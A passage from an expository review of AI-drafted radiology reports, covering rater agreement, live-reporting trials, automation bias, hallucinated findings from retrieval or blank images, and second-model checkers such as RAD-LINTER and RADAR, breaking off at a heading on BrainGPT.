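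When one expert thought that a report had an unacceptable and significant miss, another expert looking at the same X-ray and the same report agreed about 53% of the time for MAIRA-2 (0.245 + 0.379 × 0.755), 32% for the radiologists, and 12% for AIRead (0.053 + 0.069 × 0.947).

One explanation is that AIRead's obvious errors are gone and the remaining ones are matters of opinion. The other is that its remaining errors are hard to see, so each rater finds a different few and misses the rest, in which case the 5.3% is an underestimate. The ratings alone can't settle this. The CT scans don't fully settle it either, because the CT readers checked a fixed list of findings and did not judge whether a miss mattered. The Mayo seniors' second look is the better method. It reduced the number of critical errors in both kinds of report but made the model look worse compared with the radiologists.

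Ratings also depend on the raters' experience. At the Mayo Clinic, residents and seniors both rated the radiologists' reports higher than MAIRA-X's, but the difference was larger among seniors, who may be better at finding the model's errors. The raters in Seoul had one to four years of experience after specialist training.

The raters had the images and the text but didn't know the later course of the illness. In one of the Mayo examples, a radiologist's own report describes a left pneumothorax that had become smaller after a chest tube was inserted. One reviewer added that the flattened edge of the heart raised the possibility of a tension pneumothorax, in which trapped air presses on the heart, and called the omission critical. The other two reviewers changed nothing. The doctors who treated the patient presumably soon found out who was right, but the study couldn't check because its records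 could not be traced back to patients.

None of these studies measured patient outcomes. The closest substitute was same-day CT, which can confirm that a patient had an effusion but not whether it needed draining or whether leaving it out of the report delayed care. Some of the emergency radiologists in Seoul may also have seen the CT before they finished the X-ray report, which would have inflated their results.

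Rating a report also differs from using one, because a rater is told to look for errors, while a radiologist working from a draft has other patients waiting. In another study of the Korean model, five radiologists read 756 X-rays with and without its drafts. The share of drafts they found acceptable rose from 54.6% to 60.2% during the experiment, according to Radiology Business' *Radiologists see significant reduction in reading times with AI-generated reports*. The readers may have learned what the model was good at, or they may have become less careful.

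The drafts also changed what the readers found. In *Generative AI Model Significantly Reduces Chest X-Ray Reading Time*, the five readers' sensitivity for abnormal X-rays ranged from 54.2% to 80.7% without drafts and from 71.1% to 80.8% with them, so the least sensitive reader improved by at least 16.9 percentage points. Specificity ranged from 84.9% to 93.4% without drafts and from 85.2% to 87.3% with them, so the reader with the highest specificity lost at least six points. Rating the drafts alone can't predict such effects, which is why hospitals have begun to test drafts in live reporting.

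## Chest X-ray drafts tested in live reporting

In live reporting, the model drafts a report on each new patient's X-ray, and a radiologist edits it into the version that the treating doctor reads. Of the two best-documented tests, one took place in three Chinese hospitals and the other in a 12-hospital American health system.

### Janus-Pro-CXR in three Chinese hospitals

Researchers at Wuhan University and Union Hospital in Wuhan built Janus-Pro-CXR from Janus-Pro, an open multimodal model released by the Chinese company DeepSeek. Janus-Pro-CXR has one billion parameters, a seventh as many as LLaVA-Rad, and drafts a report in one to two seconds on a laptop with an 8-gigabyte graphics card. According to *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice*, the team trained it first on 384,208 images from MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert Plus, then on 11,156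 images from 27 Chinese hospitals to adapt its writing style. A separate classifier detects individual findings and passes the results to the language model.

Without human editing, the model's reports fall well short of radiologists' reports. Five radiologists with 8 to 15 years of experience compared the model's reports on 300 stored X-rays with those the hospitals had issued. A majority preferred the model's report to the hospital's in 15.3% of cases, compared with 5.2% for ChatGPT-4o.

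The trial enrolled 296 patients with suspected chest disease at hospitals in Wuhan, Zhengzhou and Luoyang. Twenty radiology residents with one to three years of experience read the X-rays. The team randomly assigned ten to work from the model's drafts and ten to write reports from scratch. For each patient, one resident from each group read the X-ray, and a senior radiologist revised the two reports before the hospital issued the final one. The five experienced radiologists then rated the residents' reports.

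| | Without a draft | With a draft | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report quality, from 1 to 5 | 4.12 | 4.36 | 0.25 (0.22 to 0.28) |
| Agreement score (higher is better) | 4.14 | 4.30 | 0.16 (0.12 to 0.20) |
| Reading time in seconds | 147.6 | 120.6 | 27.0 (19.2 to 34.8) |

The 18.3% time saving is the best supported of these results. It was nearly as large, at 16.4%, for X-rays with three or more findings. The team calculates that a radiologist who reads 200 chest X-rays a day would save 90 minutes, but this assumes that other radiologists would save as much time as the residents did. The trial did not measure how long the senior radiologists spent checking the reports, so some of the 27 seconds a draft saves a resident could be lost if the senior takes longer to check it.

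With only ten residents in each group, two or three naturally quick readers could account for part of the difference. The published interval is too narrow because it accounts only for chance variation among the 296 X-rays, not for differences between the 20 readers.

The interval for report quality, 0.22 to 0.28, is suspiciously narrow. Individual scores had a standard deviation of 0.50 with a draft and 0.80 without, so 296 pairs of scores could give an interval this narrow only if the scores with and without a draft were almost perfectly correlated. More likely, the calculation counted each of the five raters' scores separately, as if there had been 1,480 patients. The improvement is probably still real, and the smaller spread with drafts suggests that they mainly helped to prevent poor reports.

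The preference test is much weaker evidence. At least three of the five raters preferred the report written with a draft in 54.3% of cases. Raters had to choose one report or the other, so if they had no preference, a majority would still choose the report written with a draft in about half the cases. With 296 cases, the 95% interval is 48.6% to 60.0%, which includes 50%.

The agreement score compares a resident's report with the report the hospital issued, which a senior radiologist wrote by revising the residents' reports. If the senior radiologist kept sentences from the model's draft, the resident who had used that draft would score higher, whether or not those sentences were correct.

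Residents with drafts also diagnosed pneumonia more often, in 52.4% of patients compared with 36.1% for residents without drafts, a difference of about 48 patients. The researchers suggest that the drafts made residents more confident, so that "possible bilateral bronchitis" became "bilateral bronchitis". But the trial had no independent test for pneumonia, such as CT, so it can't show whether the drafts helped residents recognise real cases or led them to diagnose pneumonia in patients who didn't have it.

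The main trial excluded anyone with an earlier chest X-ray and used a single frontal view, so it provides little evidence about hospitals like the Mayo Clinic, where most X-rays have an earlier one to compare with. In the same comparison on 50 more patients who had both a frontal and a side view, the drafts saved 33 seconds.

The trial's registration number differs between versions of the paper. The first preprint, *From Bench to Bedside* by Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), gives NCT06874647 and describes six radiologists and 297 patients. Syfrah (2025), a website that republishes registry records, lists that study as an observational cohort that ran from 10 to 31 March 2025. The second preprint, from December 2025, and the final article in *Nature Communications*, from May 2026, both give NCT07117266. The record for that number, in ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Clinical Application of Automated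 Interpretation System for Chest X-Ray Images*, describes a randomised, double-blind trial with 296 patients. (Residents can see whether they have a draft, so the blinding can only apply to other people, such as the raters.)

The model also changed between versions, with the number of Chinese training images rising from 5,267 to 11,156. Yet the results barely changed, with a time saving of 18.5% in the first version and 18.3% in the last. It is safer to count this as one trial because the final article calls its trial the first prospective validation of the model, although a second trial could have replicated the first.

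### The Northwestern Medicine study

Northwestern Medicine, based in Chicago, added AI-generated drafts to its usual reporting software from November 2023 to April 2024. *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, 2025) describes the model, which is even smaller than Janus-Pro-CXR, with an 86-million-parameter image encoder and a 125-million-parameter language model. It writes reports for X-rays of any body part. Its input is a single square image, with the current X-ray on the right and the previous one on the left. The prompt includes the reason for the exam and the name of the radiologist who will read it, presumably so that the draft matches that person's style.

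Radiologists could load the draft as a template or ignore it. The researchers compared 11,980 X-rays that radiologists had reported from a draft with 11,980 that the same radiologists had read just before they started using the model. Both sets had the same mix of chest and other X-rays, and chest X-rays made up 82% of the 23,960 total. No trainee had worked on any of the reports.

The average time per report fell from 189.2 to 159.8 seconds, a saving of 29.4 seconds (15.5%), with a margin of error of 21.5 seconds. Over 11,980 X-rays, that comes to 98 hours. The article also gives the saving as "over 63" hours, which doesn't match and may come from raw times instead of the statistical model's averages. A control group of radiologists who did not use the drafts took as long per report after the launch as before it, so the saving is unlikely to come from a general change, such as faster software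 or quieter wards.

However, the comparison may have a selection effect, because the earlier X-rays were consecutive but radiologists chose which of the later ones to report from a draft. If they used drafts mainly for X-rays that looked simple, part of the saving would come from easier cases. Matching on chest versus other X-rays can't correct for this.

Radiologists made a median of 31 word changes per 100 words of draft for chest X-rays and 63 for other X-rays, but the time saved did not differ significantly between the two types. Correcting a draft may be quicker than dictating a report, even when much of the draft has to change.

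Radiologists who did not know which reports had started from drafts reviewed 800 studies, half from before the change and half from after. They found no significant difference in clinical accuracy (P = 0.41) or writing quality (P = 0.06). The raters agreed only weakly, so their ratings could easily miss a small drop in accuracy. Kendall's coefficient for clinical accuracy on chest X-rays was 0.37 with four raters, which corresponds to an average correlation of 0.16 between two raters, the same as in the Mayo Clinic study.

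Huang and colleagues also counted addenda, the corrections that radiologists add to signed reports. There were 16 without drafts and 17 with them. These counts are so small that the true rate with drafts could be anywhere from about half to twice the rate without. Addenda also capture only the errors that somebody noticed.

### Flagging an unexpected pneumothorax

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the drafts could be used to move urgent X-rays to the top of the queue. From February to April 2024, a program searched each new draft for a pneumothorax that the treating team probably did not know about. It excluded, for example, patients who had just had chest surgery, because doctors expect some air around the lungs afterward. The study was prospective and silent, so clinicians did not see the alerts.

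The program screened 97,651 X-rays and raised 78 alerts, about one a day. According to the final reports, 56 of the 78 X-rays showed a pneumothorax. In the same period, 33 X-rays showed an unexpected pneumothorax that led a radiologist to contact the treating team. The program flagged 24 of them, a sensitivity of 72.7%. With only 33 cases, the true sensitivity could be between about 56% and 85%. Radiologists had called eight of the nine missed cases small, suspected or uncertain.

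The specificity of 99.9% is less informative than it seems, because a program that never raised an alert would have scored 100%. The low number of alerts is more useful to know, because doctors soon ignore a program that interrupts them often.

An alert was ready a median of 24 seconds after the X-ray, while radiologists notified the treating team after a median of 24.5 minutes. In one case, a preliminary reading missed a large pneumothorax, and the emergency department sent the patient home, then called them back six hours later. An alert might have prevented this, but the study can't show that because nobody received one.

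### Reporting times in 2026

Northwestern has since extended its drafts to CT. AuntMinnie's *Generative AI-assisted CT reads cut reporting time* describes a comparison of 52,230 CT studies from early 2025, 21,591 of them brain scans, with matched earlier work by the same radiologists. As in the X-ray study, radiologists chose when to use a draft.

*Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times*, by Sridharan and colleagues, describes the largest time saving published in 2026. Eight radiologists at Changi General Hospital in Singapore reported 1,054 chest X-rays without AI, then reported the same X-rays with AI at least four weeks later. The median time per report fell from 2 minutes to 32 seconds, and to 12 seconds for normal X-rays.

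A commercial detection program, Lunit INSIGHT CXR, listed suspected findings, the radiologist accepted or rejected each one, and the software put the accepted findings into a template without using a language model. The assisted session always came second, after a month of practice with the tool, and some radiologists may have remembered some of the X-rays. The study didn't assess diagnostic accuracy, so it can't show whether 12 seconds was long enough.

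Radiologists removed at least one of the AI's findings in 46.7% of cases but added one in only 3.1%. The program may have flagged too much and missed little, but the same numbers would appear if radiologists checked the listed findings without searching hard for others.

A Munich study of four commercial AI tools for chest X-rays, which detect findings rather than write drafts, found smaller effects. Some readers were 6 to 17 seconds faster with the tools, but their accuracy did not improve and false positives increased, according to EMJ's *AI Speeds Chest X-Ray Reading but Not Accuracy*.

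Huang, Zhu and Ni (2026), in *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, reviewed 101 studies published up to May 2026 and judged none to have a low risk of bias. They could not pool results for any outcome because no two studies of the same outcome were similar enough. Some studies reported time savings, while others reported longer editing times. In a brain MRI study, AI assistance cut reading time from 61 to 53 seconds, but drafting the impression increased editing time.

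Claims made in December 2026 went further than this evidence. In an interview in Diagnostic Imaging's *Generative AI in Radiology* (2026), the radiologist Nina Kottler discussed research on pre-drafted reports for CT and X-ray. The article credits the drafts with better detection and greater efficiency but gives no sample size, comparison group or results. The published studies support the efficiency claim for X-rays. The evidence for better detection comes mostly from reading studies, and neither the Chinese trial nor the Northwestern study measured detection against an independent diagnosis.

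### Automation bias

A radiologist who starts from a draft may check its sentences instead of searching the whole image. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it properly, can lead a radiologist to keep a false statement or overlook a missing one.

It's hard to tell from ordinary hospital data whether wrong drafts cause radiologists to make mistakes, because drafts are most often wrong on difficult X-rays, where radiologists make more mistakes anyway. Researchers get around this by planting errors in the AI's output on randomly chosen X-rays, regardless of difficulty.

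*The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (2024) applied this method to report drafts. GPT-4 wrote simulated drafts, and the researchers planted one to three errors in half the cases. Three radiologists wrote reports by editing either these drafts or a standard template, and an independent radiologist checked the signed reports for significant errors. The design suits the question, but three readers are too few to estimate how often radiologists leave a planted error in a report.

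Most of the numbers come from experiments in which the AI gave a prediction instead of a draft. In one, clinicians who received deliberately biased predictions were only 61.7% accurate, according to AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. Explaining each prediction raised accuracy to 63.9%, which was not a statistically significant improvement. In a Brown University experiment, wrong AI results could mislead radiologists reading chest X-rays for cancer when the results contradicted their own reading (The Brown Daily Herald's *Brown researchers study effects of AI on radiologist performance* (2023)).

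Mammography studies also show that AI errors can mislead radiologists. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes a test with 60 mammograms, including 14 on which the AI had missed a finding. On those 14, radiologists without the AI had a 32% higher sensitivity than radiologists who used it. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists -- and make the error more persuasive* describes an experiment in which researchers shifted 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category without telling the six breast radiologists who used them. The radiologists often followed the altered advice, and heatmaps meant to explain the AI's reasoning made its errors more persuasive.

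The main reply is that drafts also catch findings that radiologists miss. With drafts from AIRead, the Korean model, five radiologists reading 758 stored chest X-rays saved 14 seconds per image and were more sensitive to certain findings (AuntMinnie's *Generative AI model validated in chest x-ray study*). In a smaller experiment with 35 bedside chest X-rays, reports prefilled by AI made all eight readers more accurate and brought novices up to the level of the more experienced readers (EMJ's *AI Tools Can Improve Accuracy in Radiograph Reporting*).

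Both effects can occur at once. The next table uses invented numbers for two findings, each present in 100 patients.

| | Small effusion | Misplaced catheter |
|---|---|---|
| Draft mentions it | 75 | 30 |
| Radiologist alone catches it, draft right + draft wrong | 65 + 15 = 80 | 27 + 56 = 83 |
| Radiologist with draft catches it, draft right + draft wrong | 73 + 12 = 85 | 30 + 45 = 75 |

In both columns, radiologists catch fewer of the omitted findings when they have a draft. For the effusion, the draft more than makes up for this by including findings they would have overlooked. For the catheter it doesn't, because the draft omits the problem in 70 patients. The same drafts can make radiologists better at common findings and worse at those the model usually misses, and an average over all findings could hide that decline. In the Mayo Clinic study, misplaced lines and tubes were among MAIRA-X's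 weakest points.

There is also evidence that radiologists trust AI too little. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, gave professional radiologists AI predictions and found no improvement on average, because the radiologists gave the predictions too little weight. This result might conflict with the others because a sentence in a draft stays in the report unless the radiologist removes it, whereas a prediction shown beside the image has no effect if the radiologist ignores it. If so, automation bias should be stronger with drafts than experiments with predictions suggest.

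Distrusting the drafts can also slow a reader down. One reader in the AIRead experiment was sceptical throughout and became slower with the drafts, while the others tended to accept them (Health Imaging's *Generative AI increases efficiency, quality of radiology reports*). In the study of 756 X-rays, readers accepted more drafts as they went on, and the drafts cut reading time by about a quarter (Applied Radiology's *AI-Generated Radiology Reports Show Promise in Reducing Reading Times*).

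### What each design can establish

| Design | Reporting time | Quality of reports | Patient outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents randomly assigned to drafts, every X-ray read both ways (Janus-Pro-CXR) | Yes, but ten readers per group is few | Raters' opinions, with no independent diagnosis | No, because every patient had both readings |
| Matched X-rays from before and after (Huang and colleagues) | An association, since radiologists chose when to use drafts | Could detect a large loss, not a small one | Possible in principle, but not measured |
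| Silent alerts (Huang and colleagues) | No | Accuracy of the model alone | No, because nobody acted on the alerts |
| The same X-rays read again later (Sridharan and colleagues) | Yes, but practice and memory may exaggerate the saving | Not measured | No, because the first report had already been issued |
| Errors planted in drafts | Yes, if the drafts contain realistic errors | The most direct test of automation bias | No |

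To measure the effect on patients, a hospital would have to randomly switch drafts on for some X-rays and off for others, then follow the patients. None of the studies above did this. The trial would have to be large, because most errors in reports do no harm. Suppose one in ten of the critical errors that the Mayo Clinic reviewers found would harm a patient. The rates of harm would then be 0.30% for radiologists' reports and 0.46% for MAIRA-X's. By the sample-size formula used for the Mayo study, the trial would need about 23,000 X-rays in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that difference, and more if radiologists corrected some of the model's errors before signing.

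A single large hospital could still manage that. Changi General Hospital reported 145,063 chest X-rays in the year to April 2024, so it could have supplied both groups in under four months.

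## Why chest X-ray models report findings that are not there, and whether a second model can catch them

A radiologist who edits a model's draft has to notice every false statement in it. Researchers have traced such statements to three causes: the reports the model learned from, other patients' reports in its prompt, and its tendency to predict each sentence from the ones before it.

### Comparisons with scans that do not exist

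The first attempts to stop models from writing "unchanged" when they had no earlier scan for comparison involved editing the training reports. Ramesh (2022), in *Improving Radiology Report Generation Systems by Removing Hallucinated References to Non-existent Priors*, tried two methods on MIMIC-CXR. The language model GPT-3 rewrote the reports without references to earlier scans, while a smaller model, BioBERT, picked out individual words to delete. An existing system retrained on the edited reports reached an average BERTScore of 0.2351, a gain of 2.57 percentage points. BERTScore doesn't measure how many false comparisons remained.

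*Pragmatic Radiology Report Generation* (2023) used a series of prompts to clean the reports of statements that the image can't support. One prompt rewrites mentions of conditions that have gone away, so "The left effusion has resolved" would become "No left effusion", which a reader can confirm from the current image. Mentions of past operations were the hardest to find. Their only consistent keyword was "status", from "status post", a medical phrase meaning "after".

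*Direct Preference Optimization for Suppressing Hallucinated Prior Exams in Radiology Report Generation* (2024) added a different kind of training. GPT-4 went through each report line by line. It kept lines that did not depend on an earlier exam, rewrote lines that partly did, and dropped lines that depended on one entirely. Direct preference optimization (DPO) then trains the model on pairs of texts, a preferred one $y^+$ (here the edited report) and a rejected one $y^-$ (the original):

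$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(y^+ \mid X)}{p_0(y^+ \mid X)} - \log\frac{p_\theta(y^- \mid X)}{p_0(y^- \mid X)}\right]\right)$$

Here $X$ is the X-ray, $p_0$ is the model before this training, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and $\beta$ controls how close the model stays to $p_0$. The loss falls as the edited report becomes more probable relative to the original. The two reports differ mainly in their references to an earlier exam, so training mainly affects the probabilities of those words.

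Developers have since increasingly given models the earlier scan instead, as in MAIRA-2, MAIRA-X and UniRG-CXR, so that the model has some means of judging whether a finding is "unchanged". But a model can still refer to an earlier scan when none is supplied, as MAIRA-2 probably did in the Seoul comparison. *Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation with Rich Clinical Context* (2025) found that models trained without clinical context write comparisons even for patients with no imaging history.

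The problem persists in 2026 models that take one image. In *Carving Radiology Reports at Their Evidential Joints*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave their model, RadCarve, an all-black image. Its report was a single sentence that compared the image with an earlier study and found "little overall change in the appearance of the heart and lungs". The sentence had an underscore in place of the earlier study's date, as in the de-identified MIMIC-CXR reports.

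*STRIVE* (2026) separates deciding on the findings from writing the report. A structured record lists the patient's findings, and the prompt tells the language model to use words such as "unchanged" for the stable ones. If the language model follows the prompt, a false "unchanged" can only come from a mistake in the record.

### Text from other patients' reports

STRIVE also gives its language model reports from other patients, but only as examples of style. Many systems use such reports for content too. They use retrieval, which finds the stored X-rays most similar to the new one and adds their reports to the prompt.

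In September 2026, Idoko, Olabisi and colleagues measured the effect in *When Retrieval Hurts*. They used LLaVA-1.5, a general-purpose model, without further training on 100 MIMIC-CXR studies. For each X-ray, the model wrote one report from the image alone, one with the reports of the three most similar X-rays from a pool of 400, and one with three reports chosen to conflict with the patient's findings.

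| | Image only | Similar X-rays' reports | Mismatched reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 on CheXbert labels | 0.201 | 0.402 | 0.043 |
| Reports with an unsupported finding | 32% | 80% | 98% |
| Reports with an unsupported finding that is in the retrieved text | 0% | 76% | 98% |
| Reports with eight or more words in a row copied from the retrieved text and absent from the reference | 0% | 95% | 100% |

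Retrieving relevant reports for the model doubled its F1 score, but the share of generated reports with an invented finding rose from 32% to 80%. A developer who looked only at F1 would miss this increase. Chance explains little of the increase. When Idoko and colleagues compared the image-only reports with retrieved text that the model had never received, only 18% shared an unsupported finding with that text.

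The model often copied whole passages. The longest copied run had a median length of 17 words and a maximum of 70. The copied text included "right breast is absent" and "a large thyroid goiter as seen on prior CT", the second of which attributes another person's goitre and CT scan to the patient.

The software chose the reports by comparing images. An encoder, BioMedCLIP, turns each X-ray into one vector, and the similarity of two X-rays is the cosine of the angle between their vectors $u$ and $v$:

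$$\text{similarity} = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\, \lVert v \rVert}$$

BioMedCLIP summarises the whole picture in a single vector. Much of the difference between chest X-rays comes from patient size, body position, exposure and beam direction, whereas a small effusion changes only one corner of the image. Two large men X-rayed lying in bed can therefore have closer vectors than two patients with the same small effusion. BioMedCLIP was also trained on about 15 million images and captions from biomedical papers, which probably rewarded telling a chest X-ray from a microscope slide more than telling one chest X-ray from another. The best matches in the study all had similarities between 0.860 and 0.979.

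Within that narrow band, average similarity was about the same whether retrieval led to an invented finding (0.9439) or not (0.9413), so accepting only very similar X-rays would not have helped.

Idoko and colleagues also cite the 28 X-rays without a labelled abnormality, 24 of which retrieved at least one abnormal report. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because random retrieval could give a similar count. In the test set, 72% of studies were abnormal. If the pool had the same mix, three reports drawn at random would include an abnormal one with probability $1 - 0.28^3 = 98\%$, or for about 27 of the 28 X-rays. Even if half the pool were normal, chance would give 24 or 25. So the encoder was little or no better than chance at finding normal matches for normal X-rays. This fits the anatomy explanation but doesn't prove it, and the researchers did not test anatomy separately.

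The study is also small, with 100 X-rays from only 27 patients. LLaVA-1.5 missed most of the reference findings with or without retrieval. A model that gets so little from an X-ray may be more likely to copy the text it receives, so a specialist model might copy less.

A better filter would select reports by disease. Idoko and colleagues simulated one that kept a retrieved report only if its labels overlapped enough with the patient's own. Unsupported findings in the retrieved text fell from 2.18 to 0.84 per patient, while the text still covered 60% of the patient's true findings. But the filter used labels from the reference report, which doesn't exist yet when a hospital needs a draft. With labels from the model's own image-only report, coverage fell to 16%. The filter would need a separate classifier, similar to the one that chooses findings in Maye-Lasserre and colleagues' chest CT method.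 The person typing the prompt can also introduce false text, which the section on Neuro-VL discusses for brain scans.

### Reports written without the image

Even without retrieved text, a model can rely on what it has already written. In *Rethinking Radiology Report Generation*, Cheng and Subramanian (2026) gave a model increasingly long portions of a report, along with either the real X-ray or a blank image. The more text the model had, the less difference the real X-ray made. A finding near the end of a report is therefore more likely to depend on the sentences before it than on the X-ray.

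Their remedy is to generate the report topic by topic. RadCarve similarly writes about each group of body regions separately. Yang and colleagues compared RadCarve with six other report generators in a test with a black picture. The table shows each model's average over 500 real X-rays next to its output for the black picture.

| Model | Sentences, real X-rays | Sentences, black picture | Positive or uncertain findings, real X-rays | Positive or uncertain findings, black picture |
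|---|---|---|---|---|
| CURE | 41.4 | 36 | 4.3 | 3 |
| ChEX | 6.7 | 6 | 2.9 | 1 |
| PriorRG | 3.7 | 3 | 2.2 | 1 |
| R2Gen-Mamba | 4.6 | 4 | 0.6 | 1 |
| MAIRA-2 | 5.5 | 6 | 0.9 | 0 |
| RGRG | 7.8 | 3 | 1.5 | 0 |
| RadCarve | 7.0 | 1 | 1.6 | 0 |

Four of the seven models reported a definite or possible abnormality in an all-black image. CURE described "a new left lower lobe opacity, which may represent pneumonia", although the image showed no opacity and there was no earlier scan to compare it with. MAIRA-2 reported no abnormality, but it wrote as much about the black image as about a real patient. Each model was given only one black image, so the test shows that this can happen but not how often.

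Liu and colleagues found a similar split when they gave models a blank image. Five models wrote normal reports, and five others, including MedVersa, described abnormal findings. They call a normal report a reasonable response to a blank image, but in a hospital where an image had failed to load, it would be falsely reassuring.

General-purpose models show the opposite bias. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked the leading models of late 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, questions about images that they never attached. On average, the models described the missing image without any sign of doubt more than 60% of the time. With the extra instructions that testers commonly add, most did so 90% to 100% of the time. They also asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose a missing chest X-ray and a missing brain MRI, 200 times each. It diagnosed a disease more often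 than it answered "normal" or gave no diagnosis. One plausible reason is that people who post a scan online usually have something wrong with them, while most hospital reports say that any particular disease is absent.

Withholding the image is an extreme test, and a model that fails it may still use an X-ray when given one. Covering part of a real X-ray comes closer to normal use. Lotfinia and colleagues took 452 X-rays on which radiologists had drawn a box around a finding, blacked out the box, and asked again whether the finding was present. The three multimodal models that had passed the study's swap test changed between 17.5% and 33.5% of their originally correct answers and still answered "yes" to the rest. Some X-rays had a second box that remained visible, but the range was similar (13.3% to 37.6%) for those with only one.

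In a report-writing example from Liu and colleagues, MAIRA-2 correctly reported a small pneumothorax at the top of the left lung, but still reported it after they removed that region from the image. Their own model no longer reported it after the removal.

High test scores and consistent answers can hide this reliance on language. Asadi and colleagues trained a small model on only the text of ReXVQA, a large set of chest X-ray questions. It beat every multimodal model they tested and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. In *PSF-Med* (2026), which tests whether models give the same answer when a question is reworded, MedGemma-27B was unusually consistent. But its text-only agreement, a measure of how often its answers stay the same without the X-ray, was 84% to 89%, so part of the consistency may come from ignoring the image.

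Reliance on language can also make models omit findings, as it did in the chest CT models that repeated stock reports. Maye-Lasserre and colleagues tested two other generators, which averaged 1.51 and 1.97 positive findings per report, roughly half the number in the scans.

### A second model as a checker

Cheng and colleagues built RAD-LINTER, released in November 2026, to check a report against separate evidence about the image. An image classifier gives each of nine findings a score between 0 and 1. A language model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on 1,816 examples, then compares the scores with the report without receiving the X-ray itself. It flags three types of error:

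- Omission: the score is high (above 0.6) and the report denies the finding or doesn't mention it.
- Hedging: the score is high and the report is uncertain, as in "possible effusion".
- Contradiction: the score is low (below 0.2) and the report states that the finding is present. An invented finding would fall here.

Cheng and colleagues designed the test so that a checker could not succeed by reading only the report or only the scores. They took one report that affirmed a finding and one that didn't, and paired each with a high score and a low score from other patients. Two of the four pairs agree and two conflict, so a checker that ignored either input would get exactly half right.

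On 131 such groups, RAD-LINTER flagged 97.7% of the conflicting pairs and only 0.6% of the consistent ones. A program with fixed rules for keywords and negation flagged 85.5% of the conflicting pairs and 24.4% of the consistent ones. It caught omissions as well as RAD-LINTER did, but often misread uncertain wording. The same language model without the extra training flagged 210 of the 262 consistent pairs (80%), which would make it useless in practice. On a second test, which included reports that automatic labelling programs interpreted differently, RAD-LINTER's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 93.4%.

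These figures measure how well the language model compares a report with a list of scores. They don't measure how often it finds real mistakes, because the test treats the scores as true. Suppose the classifier wrongly gave a high score to each of the nine findings in 2% of patients, independently. The language model would then wrongly flag $1 - 0.98^9 \approx 17\%$ of correct normal reports, even if it compared every report with its scores perfectly.

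RAD-LINTER's coverage is also narrow. Of the 131 groups, 99 concern an enlarged heart or atelectasis (partly collapsed lung), and none concerns a pneumothorax. RAD-LINTER doesn't check the side or size of a finding, the position of a tube, or whether an earlier scan exists, so it would miss many of the errors described above.

It is less clear whether the checker misses the same findings as the model that wrote the report. Its classifier is separate from the report generator, which helps, but the same faint signs are probably hard for both to detect. Suppose the generator misses 25 of 100 effusions and the classifier misses 20 of the same 100. If their mistakes are unrelated, both miss 5, and the checker recovers 20. If both tend to miss the faintest effusions, the classifier might miss 15 of the generator's 25, and the checker would recover only 10. The classifier's sensitivity is 80% in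 both cases. Cheng and colleagues tested radiologists' reports, not generated ones, so their results can't distinguish between these cases.

Showing the X-ray to a multimodal checker does not solve the problem by itself. Lotfinia and colleagues gave their systems 696 sentences from reports, 576 of them with an inserted error, and asked whether each sentence described the X-ray. Two general-purpose models, Gemma-4-26B and Qwen3-VL-32B, were about 29 percentage points more accurate than a language model that received only the text. But most of the sentences were wrong, so a model could score well by usually answering "no". On balanced accuracy, which averages accuracy on correct and incorrect sentences, their lead shrank to less than one point and was not statistically significant. The models' confidence also would not help a radiologist decide which answers to trust, because it was no higher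 when a correct answer depended on the marked region of the image.

### RADAR: checking edits to CT reports

*RADAR* (Sun, Jagtiani and colleagues, 2026) tests checkers on 3D scans, using real corrections. At Harborview Medical Center in Seattle, trainees write preliminary reports on emergency CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis, and senior radiologists later revise them. The researchers collected the revisions from 50 examinations as suggested edits. A model receives the scan, the preliminary report and one edit, and decides whether the scan supports the edit. It also rates the severity of the discrepancy and classifies the edit as a correction, an addition or a clarification.

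Nearly all the real edits were right, so Sun and colleagues added false ones that GPT-5.2 had written and a radiologist had confirmed as wrong. The test set has 153 real edits and 121 false ones. The paper reports accuracy but not false alarm rates. It gives accuracy for the real edits and for the whole set, so the results for the false edits can be calculated by subtraction. The table shows each model in the setting where its accuracy on the whole set was highest.

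| Model | Real edits judged correctly, of 153 | False edits rejected, of 121 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, all slices as video | 122 (80%) | 24 (20%) |
| Gemini 3 Pro, 20 slices | 101 (66%) | 89 (74%) |
| Qwen3.5-plus, all slices as video | 77 (50%) | 95 (79%) |
| Hypothetical program that accepts every edit | 132 (86%) | 0 |

Gemini 3 Pro rejected three quarters of the false edits but misjudged a third of the real ones. Those mistakes include choosing "agree" when the radiologist had chosen "partially agree", which is not a false alarm. Still, a radiologist who relied on this model would often see good corrections marked as doubtful. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted most edits, real or false.

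Severity was harder to judge. The best model was right 65% of the time, while always answering "negligible" would have been right 76% of the time, because 117 of the 153 real discrepancies were negligible. Across the whole set, no model got agreement, severity and type all correct for more than 34% of edits. Giving a model more slices did not reliably help.

RADAR covers one hospital and one part of the body, and its false edits may be easier or harder to spot than the errors a report generator makes. Sun and colleagues also left out every edit that referred to an earlier exam, because nobody can verify such an edit from a single scan. A checker that did well on RADAR could therefore still miss a false statement that a finding is unchanged.

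## BrainGPT: reports from 3D brain CT and the FORTE score

BrainGPT writes whole reports for brain CT scans, whereas the models in the RADAR test judged single edits to a radiologist's CT report. Li, Chang and colleagues (2024) present the model and FORTE, a score they designed for brain CT reports, in *Towards a Holistic Framework for Multimodal Large Language Models*. They work mainly at Taipei Veterans General Hospital and the University of California, Los Angeles. *Nature Communications* published the work in 2025, and anyone can download the weights from the *BrainGPT* page on Hugging Face.

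### 18,885 scans of patients with Alzheimer's disease

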